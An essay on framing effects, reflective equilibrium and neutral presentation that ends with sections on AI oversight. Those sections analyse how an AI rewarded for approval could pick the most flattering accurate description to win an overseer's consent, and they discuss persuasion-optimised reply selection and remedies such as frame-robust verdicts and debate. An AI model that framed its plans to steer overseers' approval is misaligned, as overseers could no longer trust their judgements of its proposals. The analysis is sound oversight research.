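Gloor sees nothing wrong with having under-defined values if a person understands and accepts this. The mistake is to assume reflection will reveal an answer and to ignore one's own convictions while waiting for it. Deciding how to reflect also takes judgement, and people may have better judgement about familiar moral questions than about how to design experiments on copies of themselves. Someone could therefore reasonably keep a conviction that cruelty is wrong while leaving harder questions open. Gloor thinks there is no single right time to stop being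 open-minded and commit to a view.

### Would different procedures agree?

All these difficulties would matter much less if different procedures led to the same verdict. The claim that they do is called the convergence hypothesis, and it has some plausibility. Two people who read the same books in opposite orders disagree most when each has read only one. Once both have read all the books and reconsidered the early ones in light of the later ones, the order may no longer affect their views.

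Nobody has carried out ideal reflection, but several researchers have simulated a simplified version of it by modelling reflective equilibrium, the method that many philosophers use to work out their views. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes the method as starting with some commitments on a subject and trying to systematise them with a theory. When the commitments and the theory conflict, the person adjusts each to fit the other until they reach an equilibrium.

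In the model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a position consists of a set of commitments and a theory. Its score is a weighted sum,

Z = α₁A + α₂S + α₃F,

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the current commitments, S how systematic the theory is, and F how faithful the commitments are to the ones the person started with. The simulated person improves the theory while holding the commitments fixed, then the commitments while holding the theory fixed, and so on. As DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects* explains, this process always reaches a point where it stops. It has to, because each change raises the score and there are only so many positions to try.

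The model makes one of Carlsmith's worries precise, because someone has to choose the weights and that choice can change which theory wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple principle scores 1 for A, 0.9 for S and 0.4 for F, since it overrules many of the person's initial judgements. A more complicated theory scores 1, 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the complicated theory wins by 0.80 to 0.77. If systematicity (S) gets 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the simple principle wins by 0.82 to 0.68.

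Framing can enter through F because the model rewards keeping the commitment the minister starts with. That commitment may be to the certain programme under the "saved" wording and to the gamble under the "die" wording. Giving F less weight would reduce this influence, but it would also make it easier for a neat theory to override what the minister cares about.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used computer simulations to test whether different views converge under this model. The process increased agreement but did not bring all the views to the same position. Freivogel concludes that more than one position can be justified, although this doesn't mean that "anything goes". Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, which simulates a whole community. Every simulated member reached an equilibrium,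 but it was surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how members deliberated.

The two results are consistent, because views can become more similar without becoming identical. Whether greater similarity is enough for an overseer depends on the decision. If two versions of the minister start far apart and end up disagreeing only slightly about how much certain deaths matter, they may still approve different programmes when the choice is close.

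These simulations are better evidence about the method than about people. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compared four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model and found that each version's performance depended on how the simulation was set up. In all four, only a fairly small share of the stopping points were full equilibria, in which the theory and the commitments fit together completely. A 2013 forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that a real person might have several equilibria, depending on the order of the arguments, or might never settle and keep changing positions as they revisited old arguments.

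Convergence would not guarantee that the result deserved any authority either. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many of those who taste it would give up all their other values to get more. If every form of reflection included tasting it, these people would all converge on valuing sweets. Agreement between procedures is more reassuring when they don't all rely on the same powerful experience or argument.

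Partial agreement may be enough for many decisions. Carlsmith points out that however much his idealised selves might disagree, none of the remotely plausible ones would want to devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. The minister's idealised selves might likewise all want some programme to fight the epidemic, even if they disagreed about which. We could call their shared verdict frame-robust, meaning that it stays the same under every presentation in a stated set.

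This seems the most promising reply to the problem of choosing a procedure, because it doesn't require us to find the best one, but we still have to decide which procedures to include. If we counted every way of changing a person's mind, including brain surgery, there would be no agreement left. The words "remotely plausible" exclude such cases, but to apply them we have to judge which changes count as improvements. That is easy for brain surgery and harder for the novel that turns its readers into egoists.

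### If there are moral facts

The discussion so far has assumed that reflection determines what is valuable for a person. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone would conclude. If they are right, reflection is a way to discover those facts, as reading a watch is a way to tell the time, and Enoch's objection to improving it no longer applies. Information, calm and careful wording are then worth having to the extent that they help people reach the truth.

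If different procedures lead one of the minister's copies to approve the certain programme and the other to approve the gamble, a realist can say that at least one of them is mistaken, unless the programmes are equally good. There would be a definite answer even though the minister's attitudes might be under-defined. The "saved" wording could be better because it leads more people to the right conclusion, even if nobody knows that it does.

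The practical difficulty would remain, because the minister cannot check the briefings against the moral facts. A realist could treat agreement between different procedures as evidence, just as we check a watch against other watches. But watches set by the same slow clock will all be slow, and people who reflect in different ways may still share a bias. Realism therefore gives us a reason to want a presentation that leads to the truth, but we would still need a way to recognise one.

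Gloor thinks moral realism is probably false, because thoughtful people can work out an idea like "doing good impartially" in several defensible ways. He also considers whether people should act as if it were true, in case it is. Someone with no firm views has little to lose by doing so, and further reflection might reveal an answer they would otherwise miss. But someone with a well-developed conviction could lose it by starting again with an open mind. If there were no moral facts, they would have given up something they cared about for a view that appealed to them partly because of the order in which they happened to reflect.

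## Does presenting both sides make a presentation neutral?

An adviser who has to brief the minister tomorrow has no time for ideal reflection. Most people who have to write something neutral aim for balance instead, treating each side the same way. A balanced briefing on the epidemic would describe both programmes in terms of both survivors and deaths. For example, it would say that 200 people would live and 400 would die under the certain programme.

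### Reading both wordings at once

Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, gave one group the disease problem in terms of survival, another in terms of deaths, and a third in terms of both. The first two groups differed about as much as Tversky and Kahneman's (1981) had. Druckman argues that the third group provides a baseline, because its choices show preferences "unaffected by a particular frame". If so, we can measure how far each wording alone shifted people's choices, which the 1981 experiment could not show.

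The argument works if the two wordings pull in opposite directions and cancel out when they appear together. The third group's choices should then fall between those of the other two. Gaines (2025) repeated the comparison in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, using 1,000 Americans who imagined running their state's pandemic policy in autumn 2020. In the scenario, lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. One way of loosening the rules would save 200 of these people for certain, and the other was the usual gamble.

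The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose the certain option, weighted to represent the country. The figures come from the *Appendix to Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025). Gaines also asked half of the respondents whether a friend, relative or co-worker had died of Covid-19.

| Wording | Everyone | Knew someone who had died | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
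| Lives saved | 57% | 66% | 54% |
| Both | 66% | 52% | 68% |
| Deaths | 52% | 46% | 48% |

Overall, the result for the combined wording did not fall between the results for the other two. To treat it as a baseline, we would have to say that both single wordings pushed people towards the gamble. It seems simpler to treat the combined wording as a third frame with its own influence. Only the people who knew somebody who had died showed the expected pattern, and there were just 119 of them.

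This is one unusual experiment. Most other researchers who repeated the disease problem during the pandemic found a clear difference between "saved" and "die", whereas the 5-point difference here could be due to chance. The 9-point gap between the combined and "saved" wordings is statistically significant with the weighting, but without it the gap is 5 points and not significant. Gaines also repeated the figure of 600 in two of the versions, which accidentally made it easier to see that the two options save the same number of people on average.

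Even the combined wording had to mention either deaths or lives saved first. Gaines listed the certain option's 400 deaths before the 200 people it would save, but began the description of the gamble with the chance of saving all 600. Starting both descriptions with deaths, or both with lives saved, would have been more consistent.

In medical experiments, showing people both survival and death figures has often had much the same effect as showing them survival figures alone. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, showed graphs about preventive surgery to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. Some saw how many patients were still alive over time, some saw how many had died, and some saw both. Those who saw only the deaths were less likely than either of the other groups to want surgery, and they answered fewer questions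 about the graphs correctly. People with both graphs may have relied on the one they found easier to read.

Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, found a similar pattern with 404 first-year medical students in China. In the scenario, of every 100 patients who had surgery, 50 survived it and 40 were alive after five years. Of every 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment but only 20 were alive after five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confidently choosing radiation) to 6 (confidently choosing surgery). When they were advising a patient, they averaged 3.41 after reading about survivors, 2.16 after reading about deaths and 3.03 after reading both. When they were choosing for themselves, the averages were 2.64, 2.28 and 2.56, and the differences could be due to chance. The published test of whether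 advisers were more easily swayed than patients is inconsistent, so it is hard to rely on.

The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes another experiment in which mixed framing produced about the same preferences as positive framing. In a different experiment from the review, however, people who saw a chart of survivors alone were less likely to want chemotherapy in addition to hormonal therapy than people who saw a chart of survivors and deaths. The second chart also gave the causes of death, so it contained information that the first did not.

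A reader who gives equal attention to two descriptions may still be influenced more by one of them, so we cannot assume that the response to both reveals a preference the reader already had. Including both is still useful, because a reader who sees how many people will be saved and how many will die cannot mistake "200 people will be saved" for "at least 200", and doesn't have to wonder why the adviser mentioned only one number. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review, recommends expressing results in more than one way. These reasons support that advice even if the response to both descriptions is no more authoritative than the response to one.

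### Wording a referendum question

A ballot paper has to be short, and millions of people must accept the result, including those who lose. The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, assesses the wording of referendum questions. Under its guidelines, a question should be clear and should not encourage voters to favour one answer over another.

For the 2014 referendum, the Scottish Government proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission tested the question in interviews and group discussions with voters, and consulted plain-language experts and campaigners. People understood the question, but the Commission concluded that "Do you agree" could lead them towards voting Yes. It recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" and the Scottish Government accepted. The original wording presents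 independence as an opinion that somebody already holds and invites the voter to share it.

The question first proposed for the 2016 referendum was "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers Yes and No. The Commission had suggested this wording as one of two possibilities in 2013, when Parliament was considering an earlier bill. When it tested the question again in 2015, some voters and campaigners objected that it mentioned remaining but not leaving. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing Yes and No with statements that the country should remain or leave. The government accepted this too.

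The Commission therefore considered a question biased if it used a phrase that invites agreement or named only one side. It also worried that people who thought the question unfair might not accept the result. That is a good reason to avoid a question that seems biased, but wording can seem fair and still influence votes. Readers of the disease problem, for example, would probably not object to "200 people will be saved", which is plain and accurate.

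Interviews and group discussions can reveal that voters misunderstand a question or find it leading, but not how many votes its wording would change. In the UK's 2016 referendum, 51.9% voted to leave the EU, so a wording that moved 2% of voters from one side to the other could have reversed the result. Nobody knows whether the revised question had an effect of that size in either direction. A large survey that randomly assigned the wordings could have estimated the difference between them, but it could not have shown which wording produced the right answer.

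The revised question still had one asymmetry, because "remain" came before "leave" both in the question and on the ballot paper. The Commission could have asked for half of the ballot papers to reverse the order. This would have balanced any advantage of coming first across the country, but the order could still have influenced individual voters.

### Equal detail in patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains treatment options and helps patients work out which they prefer. An international group of researchers, clinicians and patients maintains the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, first published in 2006. The group asks developers to let patients compare the good and bad features of every option, and to show those features in equal detail, for example with similar fonts and statistics. In its original checklist, the group also asked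 developers to give probabilities in both positive and negative terms, such as survival and death rates.

When everyone agrees on which outcomes to compare, a balanced presentation can show that one option has better results. If 40 of 100 patients are alive five years after surgery and 20 of 100 are alive five years after radiation, a decision aid that gives both figures in the same type treats the options equally, and readers can see that surgery has the better result.

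Assessors commonly check an aid's balance by scoring it against the checklist, and developers commonly do so by asking patients whether it seemed to favour one option. Scoring detects a missing side effect or a graph that only one treatment gets, while asking patients detects wording they recognise as slanted. Neither method measures whether the aid changed anybody's choice. To measure that, researchers would have to give different versions to similar groups and compare their decisions.

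The experiment in *Framing Options as Choice or Opportunity* asked 124 healthy women to consider joining a trial of a cancer treatment. Some read about an opportunity to take part, some about an opportunity to be removed from the trial, and some about a choice between the trial and standard treatment. The "opportunity" wording biased their first preferences, but the "choice" wording did not. Women who read about being removed from the trial also felt that other people endorsed it. After all the women read a decision aid that compared the two options side by side, feature by feature, the researchers no longer found a difference between the groups, and 16% of the women had changed their minds.

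The sample was small, the women had volunteered, and none of them was choosing a treatment. The result is still encouraging, and we can see why balance would help. Describing a trial as an "opportunity" draws attention away from standard treatment, much as the first version of the European question did not mention leaving. Naming the missing option and describing it just as fully corrects this. The minister's problem is different because both of the original briefings name both programmes.

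### What equal treatment leaves open

Presenting both sides requires somebody to decide which differences of opinion make a separate side. Suppose the town voting on a dam gives supporters and opponents one page each. The council has already decided that there are two sides. A group that wants a smaller dam might oppose the proposal for reasons that the other opponents reject, and a group that wants to postpone the vote has no page. Giving every group a page would let the opponents gain space by splitting up.

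The choice of considerations matters too. Druckman (2001) distinguishes equivalency frames, which give the same information in different words, from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different aspects of an issue. People may support a hate group's right to hold a rally when they think about free speech, and oppose it when they think about public safety. A leaflet could discuss both, but that would not show that they are the right two considerations or that they deserve equal space. Druckman also notes that it is hard to say what "unbiased" information would be, because we would need to know what people would have preferred under other, often ill-defined, circumstances.

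Giving each side the same number of arguments can be as arbitrary as giving each the same number of pages. If the dam's supporters have one strong argument and its opponents have five modest ones, a limit of three each would force the opponents to drop two and encourage the supporters to invent two. Without a limit, readers might count the arguments and side with the longer list. Neither rule follows from the idea that both sides deserve equal treatment.

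One side's arguments also have to come last. The council could print half of the leaflets in each order, as with the ballot papers, but an adviser with a single overseer has only one reader. Tossing a coin gives both sides the same chance of going first, but the overseer still reads the arguments in one order. Presenting them twice, in opposite orders, would show whether the overseer's verdict changed on the second reading, but the first reading might influence the second.

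Readers may want to know who supports each option, and that information can affect their choices more than the framing does. In another experiment that Druckman describes, students answered the disease problem with or without party labels on the programmes.

| Label on the certain programme | Chose it under "saved" | Chose it under "die" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 24% |
| The respondent's own party | 74% | 59% |
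| The opposing party | 29% | 18% |

The labels reduced the gap between the wordings from 44 points to 15 or 11. But under the "saved" wording, changing the label from one party to the other reduced support for the same programme from 74% to 29%. Each group had only 50 to 65 students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is very large. Druckman regards relying on the labels as less arbitrary than relying on the wording, since voters may learn something relevant from a party's support. Relying on the labels also gives party leaders more influence. A balanced leaflet could name the backers of both sides or of neither, and these two approaches might lead to different results.

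The hardest case is when the evidence is much stronger on one side. Suppose 95 of 100 engineers think the dam would be safe and five don't. Giving each group a page could suggest the profession is evenly divided. Giving them space in proportion to their numbers would avoid this, but the five might have found a flaw the others missed, so the editor would have to assess the engineering to know how much space they deserved. The leaflet can at least report how many engineers hold each view. There is no similar figure for a disagreement about values. A poll on whether cheap electricity is worth flooding a valley would show how many people in the town hold each opinion, but not how good their reasons are.

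### Testing AI models for even-handedness

An AI model that discusses politics with millions of people makes these choices in every conversation. Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality in AI is impossible, because people disagree about what would be neutral and because a model's training data, its developers' decisions and its users' questions can all introduce a slant. They think developers can still approximate neutrality, and suggest ways to do it in a single answer, across a whole system and across the market. For example, a model could decline to take a position, present several reasonable views or be open about its slant, and users could have access to models with different outlooks.

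This seems right as a general approach, because a goal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can fully achieve it. But to measure progress, a developer needs to specify what the model should approximate. Somebody has to judge which views are reasonable before a model can present "several reasonable views", just as the council had to decide who would get a page.

A test Anthropic published in November 2025 avoids part of this problem by comparing a model's answers with each other. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In a typical pair, both requests ask for the same help, one from the political left's point of view and the other from the right's. Another AI model then judged whether the two answers were equally detailed and well argued and showed equal willingness to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

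A separate measure recorded how often an answer acknowledged opposing views, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in only 28% of cases. The two results are compatible, since two equally good essays on opposite sides count as even-handed even if each ignores the other side. The test therefore measures balance between users and does not guarantee that any one user gets a balanced answer. Someone who asked for an essay in favour of a policy may not want one, but an overseer who asks for advice reads only the answer to their own question, so the balance within that answer matters more.

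OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI model graded each answer individually for five kinds of bias, including expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and adopting the emotional tone of the question. By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than earlier ones, and strongly worded questions produced more bias than neutral ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure would be low for almost any model, because most conversations are not about politics.

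Both tests depend on a model's judgement of what counts as equal, and neither measures whether readers change their minds. A model could give each side the same number of sentences in the same polite tone, but always put one side's argument last, or describe one policy's effects by the number of people who die and another's by the number who survive.

A model can also lose a text's balance when it shortens it. Alessa and colleagues (2025) compared news interviews and product reviews with AI-written summaries of them. In more than a fifth of cases, the summary changed the framing, for example by making a mixed review sound positive. If the minister's staff wrote a briefing that gave both wordings, but the minister read only an AI's summary, the summary might keep the 200 survivors and leave out the 400 deaths. The adviser would therefore have to check the summary for balance.

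### How framing affects the models themselves

An AI adviser also receives its information in some frame. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families the same question 20 times in each of two wordings. In the question, everyone in the world has to choose A or B. People who choose A survive regardless, while people who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

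The difference was large for most families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%. The two wordings are not equally explicit, though Wang and Zhang describe them as logically equivalent. The first begins, "If you choose option A, you will survive." The second states that those who chose B will die if most people choose A, and that everyone will survive if most choose B, so readers have to work out for themselves that choosing A is always safe. Some models may have failed to do so, in which case a balanced version that stated both facts might remove much of the effect.

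Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, made a more careful comparison by also measuring how often merely paraphrasing the question changes a model's decision. They used about 24,000 dilemmas on subjects such as medical triage and US Supreme Court cases. They recorded a model's decision, then rewrote the case to favour the option it had rejected. They did this by retelling the story to highlight a different value, describing the rejected option by its short-term results and the chosen one by its long-term results, or describing the rejected option more vividly. The table averages their figures for three small models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

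| Change | Decisions that changed | Changed after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting a value | 41% | 20% |
| Short term against long term | 30% | 20% |
| More vivid description | 13% | 15% |

Much of the apparent sensitivity to framing is therefore general instability. Vivid descriptions had no more influence than a paraphrase, and about half of the changes in the first row might have happened anyway. The rest may not be due to framing alone. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably think these describe different posts. Hwang and colleagues checked that the facts stayed the same, but they relied mainly on an AI model for this. They report similar patterns in larger models and commercial ones.

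Prompts meant to make the models reason more objectively did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Hwang and colleagues had more success with a method that changes a model's internal processing to tie its decisions to a fixed set of values and suppress its response to urgency and vividness.

A model's final choices can also hide its sensitivity to wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. In a classic gain-or-loss problem, Jev chose the certain option in every trial when the wording mentioned gains and in 97% of trials when it mentioned losses. Its choices were far more consistent than people's, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In a new version of the problem, Jev always chose the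 certain option, but the loss wording lowered the probability it gave the gamble by about 11 points.

The order of the answers sometimes changed Jev's choices as well. In one problem, two programmes cost the same, but one eliminated a single risk and the other prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of trials when it was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. Jev also answered a famous probability puzzle correctly every time, but got an adapted version wrong every time. A good result on the disease problem, which is just as famous, is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to an unfamiliar briefing.

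### Simulating an overseer who reads both sides

This sensitivity matters if a model has to predict what an overseer would endorse after reflecting. The minister has no time to think for a year, so a designer might ask a model to simulate a year of the minister's thoughts and report the verdict. The simulation needs a description of the two programmes, and the model can be less or more sensitive to its wording than the minister is. A model like Jev might choose the certain programme under both wordings, leading the designer to conclude that the minister's verdict was stable when the real minister would switch. A less stable model might change its verdict after a paraphrase that the minister would hardly notice.

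The designer could compare the model's predictions with decisions the minister has made under different wordings, and correct the model where they differ. That would help with quick decisions. But if the model simulated a year of reflection that never took place, the designer would have no real result to check it against. Small errors could also accumulate, because the model reads each step of its simulated reasoning before writing the next.

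A more consistent model would not necessarily be more accurate. If its designers tie it to a fixed set of values, as Hwang and colleagues did, those values may produce the same answer under every wording, even if the minister doesn't share them. A faithful simulation of a minister torn between two principles should reproduce the conflict. The designers could run the simulation many times with different briefings, as with the simulated copies in Gloor's retreat, and show the minister how often the verdict changed.

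A balanced briefing would remove some distortions before the minister, or a simulation of the minister, deliberated. It would prevent misreadings, include options that a one-sided description leaves out, and stop the minister from guessing the adviser's opinion from the choice of wording. But balance would not determine which arguments to include, which to put first or how much each should count.

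## Can an overseer's endorsement guide an AI without a neutral presentation?

Unlike the minister's adviser in most of the discussion so far, an AI whose training rewards approval has a stake in the answer it gets, and it also chooses the wording.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can describe the same plan in five accurate ways, and that the overseer would approve it with probability 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70, depending on the description. If the AI picks a description at random, the overseer approves the plan 52% of the time. If it picks the description most likely to win approval, the rate is 70%, and if it picks the one least likely to, the rate is 35%.

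Selection can also change which plan the AI proposes. Suppose the overseer would approve a rival plan 60% of the time under any description. An AI that describes plans at random does better with the rival (60% against 52%), but an AI that can choose its description does better with the original plan (70% against 60%). Rewarding approval therefore favours plans whose appeal depends on the wording, and approval is least informative about those plans. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as a shop that keeps whichever sign sells the most will end up with a persuasive sign even if nobody there knows why it works.

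### Selecting replies that change minds

The best evidence on this kind of selection comes from political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults that measured how far conversations with AI models changed their opinions. To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most.

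With two open models from Meta, this selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. For leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies may have been more alike, leaving less to select from. If so, an AI that could vary its presentations more widely would gain more from selection.

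Selection also cut the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The procedure favoured replies with more factual claims, rather than false claims as such, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Requiring every statement to be true might therefore reduce an AI's influence only a little, and the AI could still choose which true statements to present. The replies differed in content as well as wording, so the 2.32-point figure doesn't measure the effect of framing alone.

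Waiting would not fully undo the influence. In one of the experiments, about two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Developers can also use trial and error to train a model to persuade, instead of choosing between its finished replies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes small models that became significantly more persuasive this way, even towards recipients they had not practised on, though all the recipients were AI models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the recipients were people taking an online quiz for a reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade them, both when it argued for the right answer, which made people more accurate, and when it argued for the wrong one, which made them less accurate. We therefore can't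 infer from an AI's success at persuading people that it is leading them to the truth.

### Raters who respond to the wording

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If people's judgements depend on wording, the training will reward some wordings over others.

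In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 100 people who had scored various requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. The same person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by 15 points or less in 70.8%.

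Two of the requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One wording got an average score of 80 and the other 65, so an AI could make such a request seem less harmful by choosing the second wording. Another two requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Many people also gave these two requests very different scores, but the averages were almost identical (48 and 49) because some people scored one wording higher and others scored the other higher. An AI could exploit that kind of sensitivity only if it knew how a particular person would react.

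Some of the variation may have nothing to do with wording. In another set of ratings, one person scored the same polite exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The people who scored the harmful requests never rated an identical request twice, so we can't tell how much their scores would have varied if the wording had stayed the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. They also report that only two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an average shift of 17.7 points would normally require many more people to move that far. The survey therefore adds little to the larger set of ratings, which is also limited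 because it contained only seven usable pairs and a single researcher judged which were equivalent.

Inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, and excluding the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether excluding these raters would produce a better model.

### Acting only on verdicts that survive rewording

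One remedy is for the AI to act only on frame-robust verdicts. In the invented example, it would carry out the plan only if the overseer would approve it under all five descriptions. The chance of that is at most 35%, which is the chance of approval under the least favourable description. The AI would no longer gain from finding a flattering description, because a single unflattering one would be enough to block the plan.

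It is unclear what an AI should do when no verdict is robust. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a similar rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Inaction always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to lead to inaction often.

The rule would allow both of the minister's programmes, without choosing between them, if the only wordings were "saved" and "die". It would allow neither if we added the unusual third wording from the earlier example, under which the minister would rather have no programme. The AI would then do nothing while 600 people died, although the minister would approve a programme under two of the three wordings.

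The designer therefore needs a fallback. The AI could tell the minister that the answer depends on the wording, show them both briefings and let them decide. This is honest, and a minister who knew about the conflict might resolve it. But the minister might also just approve whichever programme looked better in the briefing they read last, and the AI should not treat that approval as robust.

Another fallback is to take a step that the minister would approve under every wording, such as ordering supplies that both programmes need. Kanwal and Tran similarly want an AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what the person wants. This works well if waiting does little harm. If people die while the minister decides, whether the minister thinks keeping both options open is worth those deaths may also depend on the wording.

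If the decision can't wait and the AI has ruled out inaction, it could toss a coin between the two programmes. The minister could agree to this before knowing which programme would win. This would give the AI a reason to follow the result, but the result would not show which programme the minister really preferred.

### Combining verdicts across frames

Requiring unanimity across frames lets one strange wording block a decision. The AI could instead count the overseer's endorsement under each frame as a vote and look for the option with the most support. This would produce more decisions, but the result can depend on the voting rule and on how many times each frame appears.

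Suppose an overseer ranks three options differently under three frames.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Majority voting across the three frames gives no winner. A beats B in Frames 1 and 3, B beats C in Frames 1 and 2, and C beats A in Frames 2 and 3. Whichever option the AI picks, the overseer would prefer the same alternative to it in two of the three frames.

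Another method is to give each option 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and none for a third. Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so each gets 3 points.

Suppose somebody adds a fourth presentation that rewords Frame 1 slightly without changing its meaning, and the overseer ranks the options as in Frame 1. A now has 5 points, B has 4 and C has 3. A also does best in majority voting, because it beats B by three frames to one and ties with C, while B and C each lose to another option. A has gone from a tie to a win, although the overseer has learned nothing new about the options. Rewording Frame 2 instead would have made B win, and rewording Frame 3 would have made C win.

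Picking a presentation at random has the same weakness, because an AI that writes the list of descriptions could still influence the result. Adding a second version of the most favourable description to the list of five would raise the chance of approval from 52% to 55%.

We could try to count each group of similar frames only once. A listener would probably treat "200 people will be saved" and "200 people will be rescued" as the same frame. But "200 people will go home to their families" could be a third version of that frame or a new frame that draws attention to something else. We can't tell which from the rankings, and how we classify it can determine the outcome of the vote.

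Ghafouri and colleagues think that if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A, provided the person is giving different weight to legitimate considerations in different contexts. They would not treat it this way if the person was only reacting to the wording or the order, or had no view at all. This distinction is sensible, but the 75% still depends on which contexts the researcher includes. If A wins in three contexts out of four, adding two close copies of the fourth lowers A's share to 50%.

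Counting frames is more defensible when somebody has fixed the list of frames for a reason unrelated to the result. For example, a hospital might know which three leaflets its patients receive, and how often they receive each one. The count would show how patients choose in practice, although the choices they make after reading the most common leaflet would not necessarily be the best guide to what they want.

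### Letting the overseer choose the presentation

The minister could choose how the briefing is presented, for example by asking for deaths before survivors, a table instead of a story, or the strongest objection on the first page. If reflective endorsement is supposed to express the overseer's own standards, it seems natural to let those standards govern the presentation too.

But someone has to present the choice of formats. An AI could offer "a briefing that focuses on the people we can save" or "a briefing that doesn't look away from the people who will die". Both descriptions are accurate, but each also promotes the format it describes. The AI could ask the minister how to word the options, but the wording of that question could also influence the answer.

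This regress need not be a problem, because the wording may matter less at each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rewording the menu would change the chosen format for 20% of overseers, and that the new format would change the verdict for half of that 20%. Rewording the menu would then change only 10% of verdicts. If the minister would choose the same format however the AI worded the menu, there would be no need to go back any further.

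The minister could also settle on a format before knowing what the decisions will be, perhaps with a civil servant and without the AI. That would make it harder to choose a format to produce a particular verdict. However, a format can favour a whole class of options. A rule that briefings must count survivors would tend to favour certainty over gambles in every decision like the disease problem. By choosing the format, the minister would partly be choosing an attitude to risk, perhaps without realising it.

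Another worry is that people may endorse whichever procedure shaped them. A minister briefed about survivors for a year might sincerely recommend that format to a successor.

### Letting AIs argue opposite sides

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The idea is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Debate could also help with framing, because if one AI describes a plan in the most flattering way, its opponent can give the least flattering description.

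In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 68 people with strong views about Covid-19, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning two AIs that argued opposite sides. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right.

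*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
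| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

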